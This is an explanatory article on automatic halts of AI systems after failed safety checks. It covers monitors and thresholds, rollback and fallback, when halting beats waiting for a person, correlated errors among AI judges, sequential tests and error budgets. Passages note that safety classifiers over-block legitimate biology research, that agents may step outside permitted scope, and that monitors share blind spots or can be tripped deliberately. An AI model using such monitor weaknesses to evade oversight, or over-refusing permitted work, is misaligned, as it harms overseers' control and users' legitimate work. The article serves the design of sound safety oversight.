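# Automatic halts of AI systems after failed safety evaluations

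## What an automatic halt of an AI system is

An automatic halt occurs when software stops an AI system under a rule that people set in advance, without anyone making the decision at the time. The trigger is usually a failed safety evaluation. Safety evaluations test or measure whether a system behaves harmfully, or whether someone could make it do so. Developers run them before release and on live traffic afterwards, and a failed one can stop anything from a single answer to an entire service.

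Suppose a company has given a new version of its chatbot to a tenth of its users and kept the rest on the old one. A program scores a sample of the new version's answers as they go out. At three in the morning, the share scored as harmful rises past the limit that the safety team set before the launch. What happens next depends on what the company arranged beforehand. Software could move the affected users back to the old version within minutes, or leave them on the new version but stop adding more. It could instead page the engineer on call, who reads some of the flagged answers and decides whether to switch the new version off. Or it could only display the result on a dashboard, where the team would see it when they arrive at nine.

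If the engineer switches the version off, the halt is not automatic. The first two outcomes are automatic, although people chose the measurement, the limit and the action. The rule removes only the engineer's judgement once the limit is crossed. That judgement can be useful, because the engineer might notice that the flagged answers all quote the same crime novel, which nobody could have known when setting the limit. But it also takes perhaps half an hour, during which the new version keeps answering. Whether that delay does more harm than a mistaken halt needs a separate calculation.

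Published guidance differs on which failures should trigger an automatic response and which should be left to people. The Australian government's *Statement 36*, part of a standard for AI in its agencies, asks for an automated return to the last stable version after critical failures that the agency has defined in advance. People analyse every other failure and decide what to do. Most of the difficulty is therefore in deciding which failures to define as critical. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for AI developers, puts more weight on speed. It favours automatic triggers when a failure spreads fast or a company wants to be sure it honours a threshold it committed to, and manual triggers when the monitoring has missed the problem or the choice needs careful thought.

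### Checks before release and checks in service

A gate is a rule that a system may not be released, or released to more people, until it passes a stated check. A halt at the first gate, before release, takes nothing away from users, and people usually have time to argue about it. OpenAI stopped at this point in September 2026, when it chose not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety concerns, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Gates can also come between stages of a release, for example before it expands from a tenth of users to half.

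A monitor is a program that checks a system's behaviour while people are using it. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) study a very simple monitor for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. A second model reads the answer as the LLM writes it and, at each step $t$, gives a score $s_t$ for how likely the answer is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where $s_t$ falls below a threshold $\lambda$. The alarm can stop the answer, start a stronger check or alert a human reviewer, so the same monitor can lead to an automatic halt or a human decision.

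Two kinds of error pull the threshold in opposite directions. A false alarm is a failed check on something that is in fact safe enough, and a missed alarm is a passed check on something unsafe. A higher $\lambda$ means more false alarms and fewer missed ones. In one of the methods that Schirmer and colleagues test, the developer picks a tolerable false-alarm rate $\epsilon$, collects $n$ examples already labelled safe, and takes the highest $\lambda$ for which

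$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of those examples that sets off the alarm. With 99 examples and a target of 5%, at most four may set it off. The guarantee holds on average, and only if live traffic resembles the examples, which a new kind of attack can change overnight. It also has an awkward consequence for the chatbot above. A monitor tuned this way may flag nearly 5% of the answers from a perfectly safe system, so a limit on the flagged share has to sit above that background, or the company has to compare the new version with the old one.

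After a halt, users need something in place of what stopped. A rollback returns them to an earlier version of the system. A fallback is whatever they get while the halted system is away, such as an older or weaker model. Engineers call a mechanism a circuit breaker if it cuts off activity when a measurement crosses a limit and restores it under stated conditions. (In AI research "circuit breaker" also names an unrelated training technique that interrupts harmful outputs inside a model.)

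### How much a halt can stop

| Level | What stops | What users lose |
|---|---|---|
| One response | A single answer, before it starts or partway through | That answer, sometimes the thread of the conversation |
| One task | A run of many steps by an AI agent | Work in progress, possibly left half done |
| One user account | One person's or customer's access | Everything for that user, nothing for the rest |
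| One feature | A function such as web browsing | That function |
| Spread of a new version | Further release, or the release so far | The improvements, while the old version goes on answering |
| A whole model | Every use of that model | Whatever only that model does well, plus any product that depends on it |
| A whole service | All the models behind a product | The product |

Automatic halts of single responses are already routine. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how they work on its high-end Fable line. Classifiers, programs trained to sort text into categories, check every request and everything the model reads for it, including files and search results. If a request looks like an attempt to build malware, Anthropic's software blocks it, reruns it on a less capable Opus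 model and shows a notice naming the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If a request tries to extract the model's reasoning, the software blocks it without rerunning it on another model.

Halting one response takes little from the user, but repeated halts can add up, and a virologist loses the use of much of the model. Anthropic describes these blocks as intentionally broad and does not currently recommend Fable for professional biology research, because the classifiers catch a large fraction of legitimate work in that field.

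A classifier can also cut an answer off midway. Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals* lists this separately from a refusal by the model itself, which arrives as ordinary text. After a cut, the developer has to remove or reword the offending turn, or clear the conversation, before the same model will continue. How much of the answer the user sees before the cut depends on the monitor. Schirmer and colleagues' simple threshold monitors flagged wrong mathematical solutions after about half the steps.

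An agent is a model that works through many steps of a task with tools and little supervision. Halting a task is messier because a stop at step fourteen of twenty may leave files half rewritten or an order placed but unrecorded. Fallbacks also need more care. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the fallback setting on a request does not carry over to model calls that start inside the agent's tools, so developers have to set up each of those separately.

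O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest account of the middle levels. A company can block named users, or keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who retain access when everyone else loses it. It can also cap prompts per hour, reduce the amount of text the model can process at once, or cut the model's access to outside tools. These measures let a developer restrict dangerous uses while other uses continue, though some dangerous use can still get through. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company decides against exempting its listed customers because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

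Withdrawing a whole model is a much larger loss, since other companies have built products on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic harm, and they want developers to agree beforehand with safety-critical customers on fallbacks, including human operators. They also allow for withdrawing earlier versions when nobody knows whether those share the fault. If no other model is available to run the product, the whole service stops.

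An automatic halt can also withdraw a model when the fault is in a product built on it. In April 2026, Anthropic traced a month of complaints about worse answers to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool, and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the interface through which other companies use the models was unaffected. The complaints were about quality, not safety, but a rule that automatically withdrew the model in response would have deprived unaffected customers of a working model.

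### Why ordinary software practice does not carry over unchanged

When a web server crashes, it returns an error code, and operators build alarms on the rate of these codes. A harmful answer from an AI system is returned as an ordinary success. Requests that Anthropic's classifiers decline also return code 200, the standard web code for success, with a field that marks the response as a refusal. Anthropic warns that monitoring based on error rates misses these refusals. It advises developers to log each refusal and each answer from a fallback model, then set an alert on the gap between the two counts.

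An automatic halt therefore needs a way to judge the content, and the available methods vary in quality. In the experiments of Schirmer and colleagues, a classifier trained for the specific kind of text caught nearly all the harmful answers. Llama Guard, a safety classifier without such specific training, caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a collection of human attempts to provoke a chatbot. A server's crash alarm doesn't have this problem, because detecting that a server is down doesn't require judging content.

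Outputs also vary from run to run. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls, but setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because of how the hardware groups requests together, and all 1,000 matched once the company changed the software that handles the grouping. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that OpenAI's small gpt-4o-mini model gave a different output about a quarter of the time at temperature zero.

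A model's answers to the same request can differ in safety as well as wording. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and had another model label every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests drew different labels under different settings. At temperature zero the figure was still 5 to 12%, partly because the labelling model was itself inconsistent. Labels varied most for requests for copyrighted text and hardly at all for requests about self-harm, so the instability may be milder for the gravest harms. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones. Still, given this variation, getting a refusal after resending a flagged request does not show that the alarm was false. Ordinary programs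 have intermittent bugs too, but a language model's output varies by design, so a monitor has to estimate how often the model gives unsafe answers.

An automatic halt can also come too late. O'Brien and colleagues point out that some harms take time to develop, for instance while users work out new methods of misuse. In another of their scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour after a long safe period, and journalists later discover that people are using the model to destabilise a small country. No live check would have crossed its limit on the night of the change. Even ordinary faults can go unnoticed for weeks. Three bugs degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025, and the first complaints were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company's evaluations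 missed the decline, partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*). This was again a quality problem, but an automatic halt would have missed a similar safety problem for just as long, and a late halt cannot take back the answers that people already have.

The standard remedy for a bad software release is to go back to the earlier version, but this can itself be unsafe. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a Google book on engineering, describes the conflict for software in general. Reliability calls for a return to the last good version, but that version may contain security holes that engineers have since closed. The chapter suggests compromises between allowing every rollback and forbidding all of them, such as a list of versions to which nobody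 may return. The same reasoning applies to chatbots. An older version may have been safe enough when it passed its checks, but attackers have had months to learn since then, and it can give way to a trick that the newer version resists.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes, as a design requirement, that nothing in how a company deploys a system may ever block a rollback or an emergency shutdown. If a model has run with more capability or autonomy than its safeguards could handle, and losses have followed, the paper also proposes keeping it halted until someone has validated the safeguards against the capabilities it has shown, rather than restarting it on a timer.

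An automatic halt requires the developer to still control the system. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that no one can then recall the model or roll back every copy. Hosting sites can take it down, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones can keep a local copy or find one elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Anyone with the weights can also remove the safeguards, including whatever would have triggered a halt. Developers can still stop copies on their own servers, but the last effective check on the model as a whole is the one before publication. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers of such models to test more than they would for a closed one, including how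 the model behaves after someone has deliberately retrained it to be harmful.

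## When halting at once beats waiting for a person

When the chatbot fails its check at three in the morning, waiting for a person costs nothing if the new version is safe. If it is unsafe, users get harmful answers for as long as the wait lasts. Halting at once interrupts the service either way. The choice depends on five quantities:

- $p$, the probability that the system is unsafe, given that it has failed the check
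- $H$, the harm per hour if it is unsafe and keeps running
- $C$, the cost per hour of being out of service
- $F$, the one-off cost of halting and restoring
- $D$, the hours until a person can decide

An unsafe system does $H \times D$ of harm during the wait, so the expected harm is $p \times H \times D$. A halt of the same length costs $C \times D + F$. Assume for now that the person then decides correctly. Whatever follows is the same in both cases and drops out, so halting at once is better when

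$$pHD > CD + F, \quad\text{or}\quad D > \frac{F}{pH - C}.$$

The second form gives the break-even wait, but only if $pH$ is larger than $C$. Otherwise each hour offline does more harm than it prevents, so waiting is better than halting at once, however long the person takes.

The formula slightly overstates the cost of halting at once. If the system turns out to be unsafe, the person will halt it anyway and the company will pay $F$ then, so $F$ is an extra cost only after a false alarm. Replacing $F$ with $(1-p)F$ corrects this, but nobody knows $H$ well enough for the correction to matter much.

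### A worked example

Suppose that 1% of a company's releases are unsafe, and that its check catches 90% of those but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. (These figures are invented; the section after next covers measured error rates.) Out of 10,000 releases, 100 are unsafe, and 90 of them fail. Of the 9,900 safe releases, 495 also fail. That makes 585 failures, of which 90 are unsafe releases, so $p$ is about 15%. Most failures are false alarms, even though the check catches 90% of unsafe releases, because safe releases outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1.

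Now let $H$ be $200,000, $C$ $20,000 and $F$ $50,000. The expected harm from waiting is about $30,800 an hour, which is $10,800 more than an hour offline costs. At that rate, halting makes up for the $50,000 after about 4.6 hours. If the engineer on call needs half an hour, the company should wait, because waiting costs about $15,000 in expected harm and halting costs $60,000. If nobody will look until the team arrives at nine, six hours later, halting costs slightly less, at $170,000 against $185,000 for waiting.

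A good fallback affects the choice between halting at once and waiting more than a moderately faster engineer does. If users can switch to an older model and $C$ drops to $5,000, the break-even wait falls to about 1.9 hours.

The same calculation can take the length of the wait as given and find the highest false-alarm rate at which halting at once is still worthwhile. *RESCUE* (2026) derives such a break-even rate for robots controlled by AI models, using what stopping doomed attempts early saves and the added loss from interrupting a good one, including the reset and the new attempt. Above that rate, never stopping is better. In the chatbot example, with a six-hour wait, halting at once is worthwhile if the check fails fewer than about 5.5% of safe releases. With a half-hour wait, the limit is about 0.6%.

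### What the person adds

This calculation assumes that the person never makes a mistake. Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000) gives an older, more general version of the comparison, which requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both the human and the machine. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a case study on environmental predictions, also counts the cost of review. If reviewers can handle only so many cases, its policy sends them the ones with the largest expected saving, so each extra reviewer saves less than the one before.

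In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered requiring nuclear plants to automate more of their emergency actions. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, its staff assumed that automated controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful first period and once in 1,000 later on. The staff judged automation worth a medium priority at an estimated cost of $72 million, although they thought a closer analysis could change the priority score by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000 they closed the issue without a new requirement, because better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

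The argument from reliability does not carry over to AI. A reactor's automatic controls are, on these assumptions, a hundred times more reliable than a stressed operator, whereas the chatbot's check misses a tenth of unsafe releases and most of its alarms are false. That leaves the argument from speed, on which Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies heavily. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors to expect automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. ONR presents this figure as a design principle, not as a measurement of how long people need. It reasons that operators are most likely to err just after a fault, when many alarms are sounding and they do not yet understand the situation. ONR accepts shorter times for simple cases, such as a crane driver who is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane.

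An automatic halt can also improve the human decision, because the engineer reads the flagged answers and decides whether to restore the system while no harm is accumulating. If people judge better without that pressure, halting is worth somewhat more than the formula implies. ONR lets operators start a safety system early, but says the design should prevent them from switching off one that is responding correctly while the signal persists. That rule would be too strict for AI, because the engineer is there to overrule false alarms, and at $p = 15\%$ most alarms are false.

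### Requiring two failed checks

Halting only when a release fails two different checks reduces false alarms. If the checks' errors are independent, an unsafe release fails both 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and a safe one 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). Among the 10,000 releases, 81 unsafe ones and about 25 safe ones would fail both, so $p$ rises to about 77%. The break-even wait falls to 23 minutes, so the company should now halt the chatbot at once rather than wait half an hour for the engineer.

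However, 19 of the 100 unsafe releases no longer trigger the halt. One passes both checks, and 18 fail only one. About 940 safe releases also fail only one, so $p$ is just 2% after a single failure. The sensible response is therefore to page the engineer and leave the system running.

The value of a second check comes almost entirely from its independence, which is hard to get. If the chatbot's flagged answers all quote the same crime novel, a second classifier trained on similar data will probably flag them wrongly too, so its agreement adds little evidence. Two studies measure how common such shared errors are among language models used as judges, which grade other models' outputs.

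In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The nine judges supplied about as much information as two independent ones. Each was right about 68% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

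Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a milder loss among ten judgements from five small open models, each prompted in two ways. The average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors was 0.21. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

gives 3.5. Leading models did worse on this measure. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right over 90% of the time on a general test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. On answer pairs from a safety dataset the correlation was 0.60. The three were right 71% of the time on average there, and a majority vote among them only 68%.

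The example can include these correlations. If the two checks' errors have correlation $\rho$ among both safe and unsafe releases, a safe release fails both checks with probability $0.05^2 + \rho \times 0.05 \times 0.95$, and a similar term raises the share of unsafe releases caught.

| Rule for halting | Unsafe releases halted | Safe releases halted | $p$ after a halt | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
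| One check fails | 90% | 5% | 15% | 4.6 hours |
| Both fail, independent errors | 81% | 0.25% | 77% | 23 minutes |
| Both fail, correlation 0.21 | 83% | 1.2% | 40% | 50 minutes |
| Both fail, correlation 0.56 | 86% | 2.9% | 23% | 1.9 hours |
| Either fails, independent errors | 99% | 9.75% | 9% | None: halting never pays |

If the two checks' errors are as correlated as those of the leading models, adding the second check helps about as much as the cheaper fallback did. A company that assumed the checks were independent would expect a quarter of its halts to be wrong, when three quarters would be.

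Buying the second check from another developer may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from one company. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07 on the general test, so a weaker check of a different kind can be more useful as the second check. A count of user complaints might be better still, since people and classifiers are unlikely to make the same mistakes.

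Engineers who design reactor protection have the same difficulty. In *How to integrate correctly hardware common cause failures in frequency calculations?*, Brunelière, Rath and Qin (2014) modelled a system that shuts down a reactor when two of four channels call for it. They calculated a false shutdown every 4.8 years with the usual allowance for several parts failing together, and every 250 years if failures were independent. They considered the first figure too pessimistic, because technicians usually repair one fault within hours, before the next appears. AI checks with a shared blind spot fail on the same input at the same moment, which leaves no time to repair one before the next fails. The reactor design also has rules for faulty inputs. With one, a shutdown takes two votes from the remaining three channels; with two, it takes one vote from the remaining two; and with three or more,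 the reactor shuts down automatically. An AI company has to choose a similar default for when its monitor crashes.

### Checking repeatedly as data arrive

A live monitor checks a release repeatedly, which raises the odds of a false alarm. If the chatbot's monitor ran an independent check every hour, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a safe version would fail at least once on 71% of days. Checks on accumulating data overlap, so the odds rise more slowly, but the increase is still large. *Chapter 11 Sequential methods and trial protocols*, from a textbook on clinical research, reports a simulation in which ten looks at data on a useless treatment produced a false positive 19% of the time at the usual 5% threshold. Anyone who keeps repeating this kind of test is certain to get a false positive eventually.

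Statisticians solved this problem during the Second World War. The test in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) compares two hypotheses after every observation and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough for either. Say a safe chatbot gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an unsafe one 3%. After $k$ harmful answers out of $n$, the likelihood ratio is

$$R = \left(\frac{0.03}{0.01}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{0.97}{0.99}\right)^{n-k}.$$

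Each harmful answer triples $R$ and each harmless one reduces it by about 2%. If the company accepts a 5% chance of each kind of error, then under Wald's boundaries the software halts the chatbot when $R$ reaches 19 and passes it when $R$ falls to 1/19. Three harmful answers among the first 20, or four among the first 75, trigger a halt. A version that gives no harmful answers passes after 145 answers.

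Penn State's *Lesson 9*, part of an online statistics course, calls the test impractical for medicine because a patient's outcome may take months to learn and doctors can't make the next patient wait for it. A chatbot gives thousands of answers, and a classifier can score each one in moments, so this objection mostly doesn't apply. However, the formula assumes that answers are independent, and one determined user can elicit thirty harmful ones in an hour. It also assumes that the classifier's labels are correct.

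Clinical trials look at their data a few times at planned intervals instead, with a stricter threshold at each look. The threshold applies to the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatments were equally good. (It has nothing to do with the $p$ of the decision rule.) These are the thresholds for five looks with an overall false-alarm rate of 5%:

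| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's rule gives the best chance of stopping early, but many researchers dislike it because a trial can finish with a result that would have counted as significant if nobody had looked at the data earlier. O'Brien and Fleming's rule avoids most of that problem by making an early stop almost impossible. Pocock's rule is usually the better choice for a new AI version, because most of the benefit of halting an unsafe version comes from halting it early, and the company's final p-value doesn't have to meet a journal's standards.

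Early stopping tends to exaggerate the measured effect, which could mislead whoever investigates afterwards. In another simulation from the same textbook, the true effect of a treatment was 0.35, but the average estimate from trials that reached significance was 0.53, because trials tend to cross the threshold after a lucky run of data. The harm rate measured at an automatic halt will likewise tend to be too high.

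Planned looks do not suit auditors who hunt for a system's weak spots, because they choose each test after seeing the last result. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat such an audit as a series of bets. The auditor starts with one dollar and bets that the next case will expose a failure. If the system is good enough, the bets are at best fair, and a gambler making fair bets has at most a one in twenty chance of ever turning one dollar into twenty. An auditor who reaches twenty dollars can therefore declare a failure with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, however they chose the cases and whenever they stopped. In the experiments, reaching that threshold took as few as 15 to 25 cases when the auditor knew where the fault was.

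A system takes longer to pass than to fail. Zhou and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can usefully conclude that an audit has found nothing until the auditor has used up a number of cases fixed beforehand. Software may therefore halt a system as soon as the evidence allows, but a decision to restore it or give it to more users should wait for a full set of tests. Zhou and colleagues also adapt the method to failures that begin partway through, by spreading the bets over possible starting times. A live monitor needs this because a chatbot that passed its tests can meet a new attack days later.

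A rule of this kind lets the 5% in the worked example apply to the whole monitoring period and keeps the calculation of $p$ valid. Otherwise, $p$ falls with every extra look at the data. Trials still leave the final decision to a committee that also weighs side effects and outside evidence, and Penn State warns that "No statistical method is a substitute for judgment." But a trial committee can usually take days to decide.

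### Where the calculation breaks down

The least reliable input is $p$, because it depends on how many releases are unsafe to begin with. If that share is 0.1% instead of 1%, the same failed check gives a $p$ of 2%. If it is 5%, $p$ is 49%. A company that has made only twenty releases can't tell which of these shares is right, but it can calculate how high the share must be to justify halting at once. If a person would take six hours to respond, halting is better than waiting when more than about 0.9% of releases are unsafe. People who disagree about the exact share may still agree on whether it is above 0.9%. In the worked example they might well disagree about that too, since 1% is barely above the threshold.

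An average estimated from past releases can also miss rare catastrophes. Suppose that 99 out of 100 unsafe releases do $20,000 of harm an hour and the hundredth does $18 million. The average is still about $200,000, so the rule gives the same result. But a company that estimated $H$ from its first fifty unsafe releases would more likely than not have seen none of the catastrophic ones, so it would put $H$ at $20,000 and conclude that halting is never worthwhile.

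Some harm comes from a single action rather than building up hour by hour. An AI agent with access to a firm's bank account may do nothing wrong for a day and then make one transfer that nobody can reverse. ONR's approach suits such cases better than a rate of harm does. A nuclear operator must work out the latest moment a safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe state, then show that staff can finish their part before then, with time to spare. If the agent could make the transfer before a person could step in, a human decision offers no protection, and the only options are to halt automatically or accept the risk.

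Other harms are hard to price. Many people would refuse to say how many dollars of lost service equal one death. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for dropping the assumption that every good can be traded off against every other. Under a non-Archimedean utility, no amount of a lesser good makes up for the loss of a greater one. Taken literally, this would always halt the system, because $p$ is never zero. A more workable version is a list of conditions that a high score elsewhere can't offset. *Right-to-Act* (2026) proposes this for actions by AI systems. If any required condition fails, the system defers, escalates to a person or asks for more information. Such rules can also work against halting. In the paper's example, an online platform's AI is about to suspend a user's account because of repeated flags and a high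 confidence score, and the protocol is meant to hold the suspension back. Cutting someone off is itself an action that can damage a reputation or a business.

A halt can also do harm. If a hospital depends on the system, $C$ may include deaths and may climb steeply after the first hour. A fallback can be dangerous too. If attackers have learned to trick the older chatbot into doing an average of $15,000 of harm an hour, the fallback's $C$ rises from $5,000 back to $20,000 and the whole advantage is gone. Someone who knows what trips the monitor could also trigger it on purpose to shut down the service for everybody.

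The effect of a halt can matter more than the accuracy of the alarm. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) studies alarms that stop an AI agent's attempt at a task and start a new one. With the same alarm, the share of tasks completed falls by five percentage points if new attempts never succeed, stays level if they succeed 10% of the time, and rises by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time. Even a perfect alarm doesn't increase the number of tasks completed if new attempts never succeed, although it saves the resources that continuing would have used.

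### The argument over precaution

The precautionary principle holds that the threat of serious or irreversible harm can justify protective measures before anyone has proved that the harm will happen. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the principle to AI regulation, distinguishes a reading that requires action from one that merely permits it. Under the first reading, a failed safety check requires a halt whenever a catastrophe is possible. Under the second, uncertainty about the probability of catastrophe does not justify failing to have an automatic halt ready.

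The main argument for precaution is that a company can usually restore a system it has wrongly halted, but it can't take back instructions for a weapon. Halting also gives the company time to find out whether the alarm was real, which matters most when nobody knows $p$. And as the example of the hundredth release shows, a company that relies on ordinary experience tends to underestimate rare disasters, so if it waits for evidence of large harms, it will set its limits too loosely.

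Critics reply that caution can also cause harm. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), which *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* cites, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option, including doing nothing, carries risks, so the principle forbids them all. A halt that cuts off a hospital is a good example of caution creating a risk. At $p = 15\%$, about 85% of automatic halts would stop safe systems.

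Another objection comes from the debate about whether AI systems might be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) points out that the precautionary principle needs a threshold, some probability above which precautions begin. People who are too uncertain to place a system on either side of the threshold can't apply the principle with any confidence, so it doesn't avoid the problem of the unknown $p$. Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this, because if the imagined catastrophe is large enough, any probability, however small, is enough to justify precautions.

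The critics are right about the strong reading of the precautionary principle, but both sides make the weaker one more philosophical than it needs to be. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* discusses a version that calls only for relatively cheap measures, and an ordinary cost calculation already tends to favor cheap halts. With $C$ and $F$ both at $5,000 and a six-hour wait, halting the chatbot is worthwhile once $p$ exceeds about 3%. The principle adds to this calculation mainly when the possible harm is irreversible and would occur before a person could act. In those cases, a company can reasonably halt at a lower $p$ than its cost estimates justify, provided it has checked that nobody's safety depends on the system staying on.

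## Error budgets and how they carry over to safety

The break-even rule depends on $p$, the probability that the system is unsafe, which few companies can estimate well. Engineers who keep large web services running use a method that doesn't require this estimate. They agree in advance on an error budget, which is how much a service may fail in a given period, and on what they will do if the service exceeds it. Google uses this method in what it calls site reliability engineering (SRE), and some recent proposals extend it to AI systems.

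### From a target to a budget

The method starts with an indicator, a number that measures how well the service is working. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of an engineering handbook, recommends dividing good events by total events, for example successful web requests by all web requests. The company then sets a target for the indicator, known as a service level objective (SLO). The error budget is 100% minus the target. If the target is 99.9% and the service receives three million requests in four weeks, 3,000 of them may fail. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, the same target allows 43.2 minutes of complete failure.

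Google considers 100% reliability the wrong target. Several parts of a system will sometimes fail together, no matter how many spares the company buys. Even if the service never failed, customers would still see some failures, because anything between them and the service can fail too. Changes are also the most common cause of outages, so a team that was allowed no failures could never update its software.

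The burn rate measures how fast a service is spending its budget:

$$\text{burn rate} = \frac{\text{observed failure rate}}{\text{tolerated failure rate}}.$$

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out at the end of the period. A service with a 99.9% target that fails completely has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up its monthly budget in 43 minutes. The share of the budget spent is the burn rate multiplied by the fraction of the period that has passed. A burn rate of 14.4 for one hour of a 720-hour month spends 14.4/720, or 2%, of the budget.

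Google's *Alerting on SLOs* suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its error budget in an hour or 5% in six hours, and filing a ticket for the next working day when it uses 10% in three days. A simpler alarm would go off whenever the failure rate over ten minutes reached 0.1%, but it could go off 144 times a day while the service still met its target. Google also adds a second window, a twelfth as long as the first, so that the alarm stops soon after the failures do.

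These alarms only summon people. Any restriction on the service comes from a separate written policy.

### What an exhausted budget stops

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives Google's model policy for a mobile game whose developers release new server code every day. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the game is back within its target. Security fixes are exempt, as are repairs urgent enough that everyone drops their other work. The developers must work on reliability if their own code or procedures caused the excess errors, but they may keep building features if the cause was, say, a company-wide network fault. After any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team writes a review with at least one top-priority fix. The chief technology officer settles disagreements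 about the calculation or the response.

The team sets this rule in advance, but it is not an automatic halt, because people apply it and an executive can decide either way. Google's general advice is even less strict, since the parties renegotiate the policy if the budget runs out and some of them think the agreed response is inappropriate.

For AI, the larger problem is that the freeze stops new changes but leaves the current version running. Freezing changes makes sense for Google, since changes cause roughly 70% of its outages by Thurgood's figure. But if the running version is causing the harm, the company needs to roll it back. In one of Google's examples, a new version fails on every request until engineers revert it four hours later, which uses up 13% of a four-week budget. If the engineers had waited for the budget to run out, users would have had about 31 hours of failures, and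 a freeze on new releases would still not have ended them.

Freezing releases also may not keep a chatbot as safe as it was, because a new attack can make it more dangerous even if nobody changes it. The freeze would then block an improved version, unless the exemption for security fixes covers it. That exemption would be hard to police, since a company could describe almost any new model as safer than the last.

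*Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) treats a freeze as a last resort even for ordinary software. If developers keep writing features during a freeze, they release them all at once afterwards, and Google expects unusually many failures in the week after a holiday freeze. The paper also describes an override, called a silver bullet, that lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze. They may use it only rarely, and each use counts as a failure that requires a review.

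How long a freeze lasts depends partly on how the budget period is defined. If the budget resets each calendar month, exceeding it on the first day stops releases for the whole month, while exceeding it on the 28th may not stop any. With a rolling 30-day window, a failure stops counting once it is 30 days old, so a service that uses its whole budget in one day stays frozen for a month. Hilton and colleagues also want the team to be confident that the failure will not recur before it resumes releases. For safety, this is the condition that matters, because a flaw in a chatbot's safeguards does not go away with time.

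*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the response to the running system. Its error budget for AI agents counts actions based on invented information, steps outside an agent's permitted scope and policy breaches, along with conventional failures. While plenty of the budget remains, the company lets its agents do more on their own. As the budget shrinks, more decisions go back to human reviewers, and once it is empty, no agent gets any more autonomy. This is closer to what safety requires, but cost overruns draw on the same budget as policy breaches, so a company that saves money can commit more breaches before the budget runs out.

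### A safety budget for the chatbot

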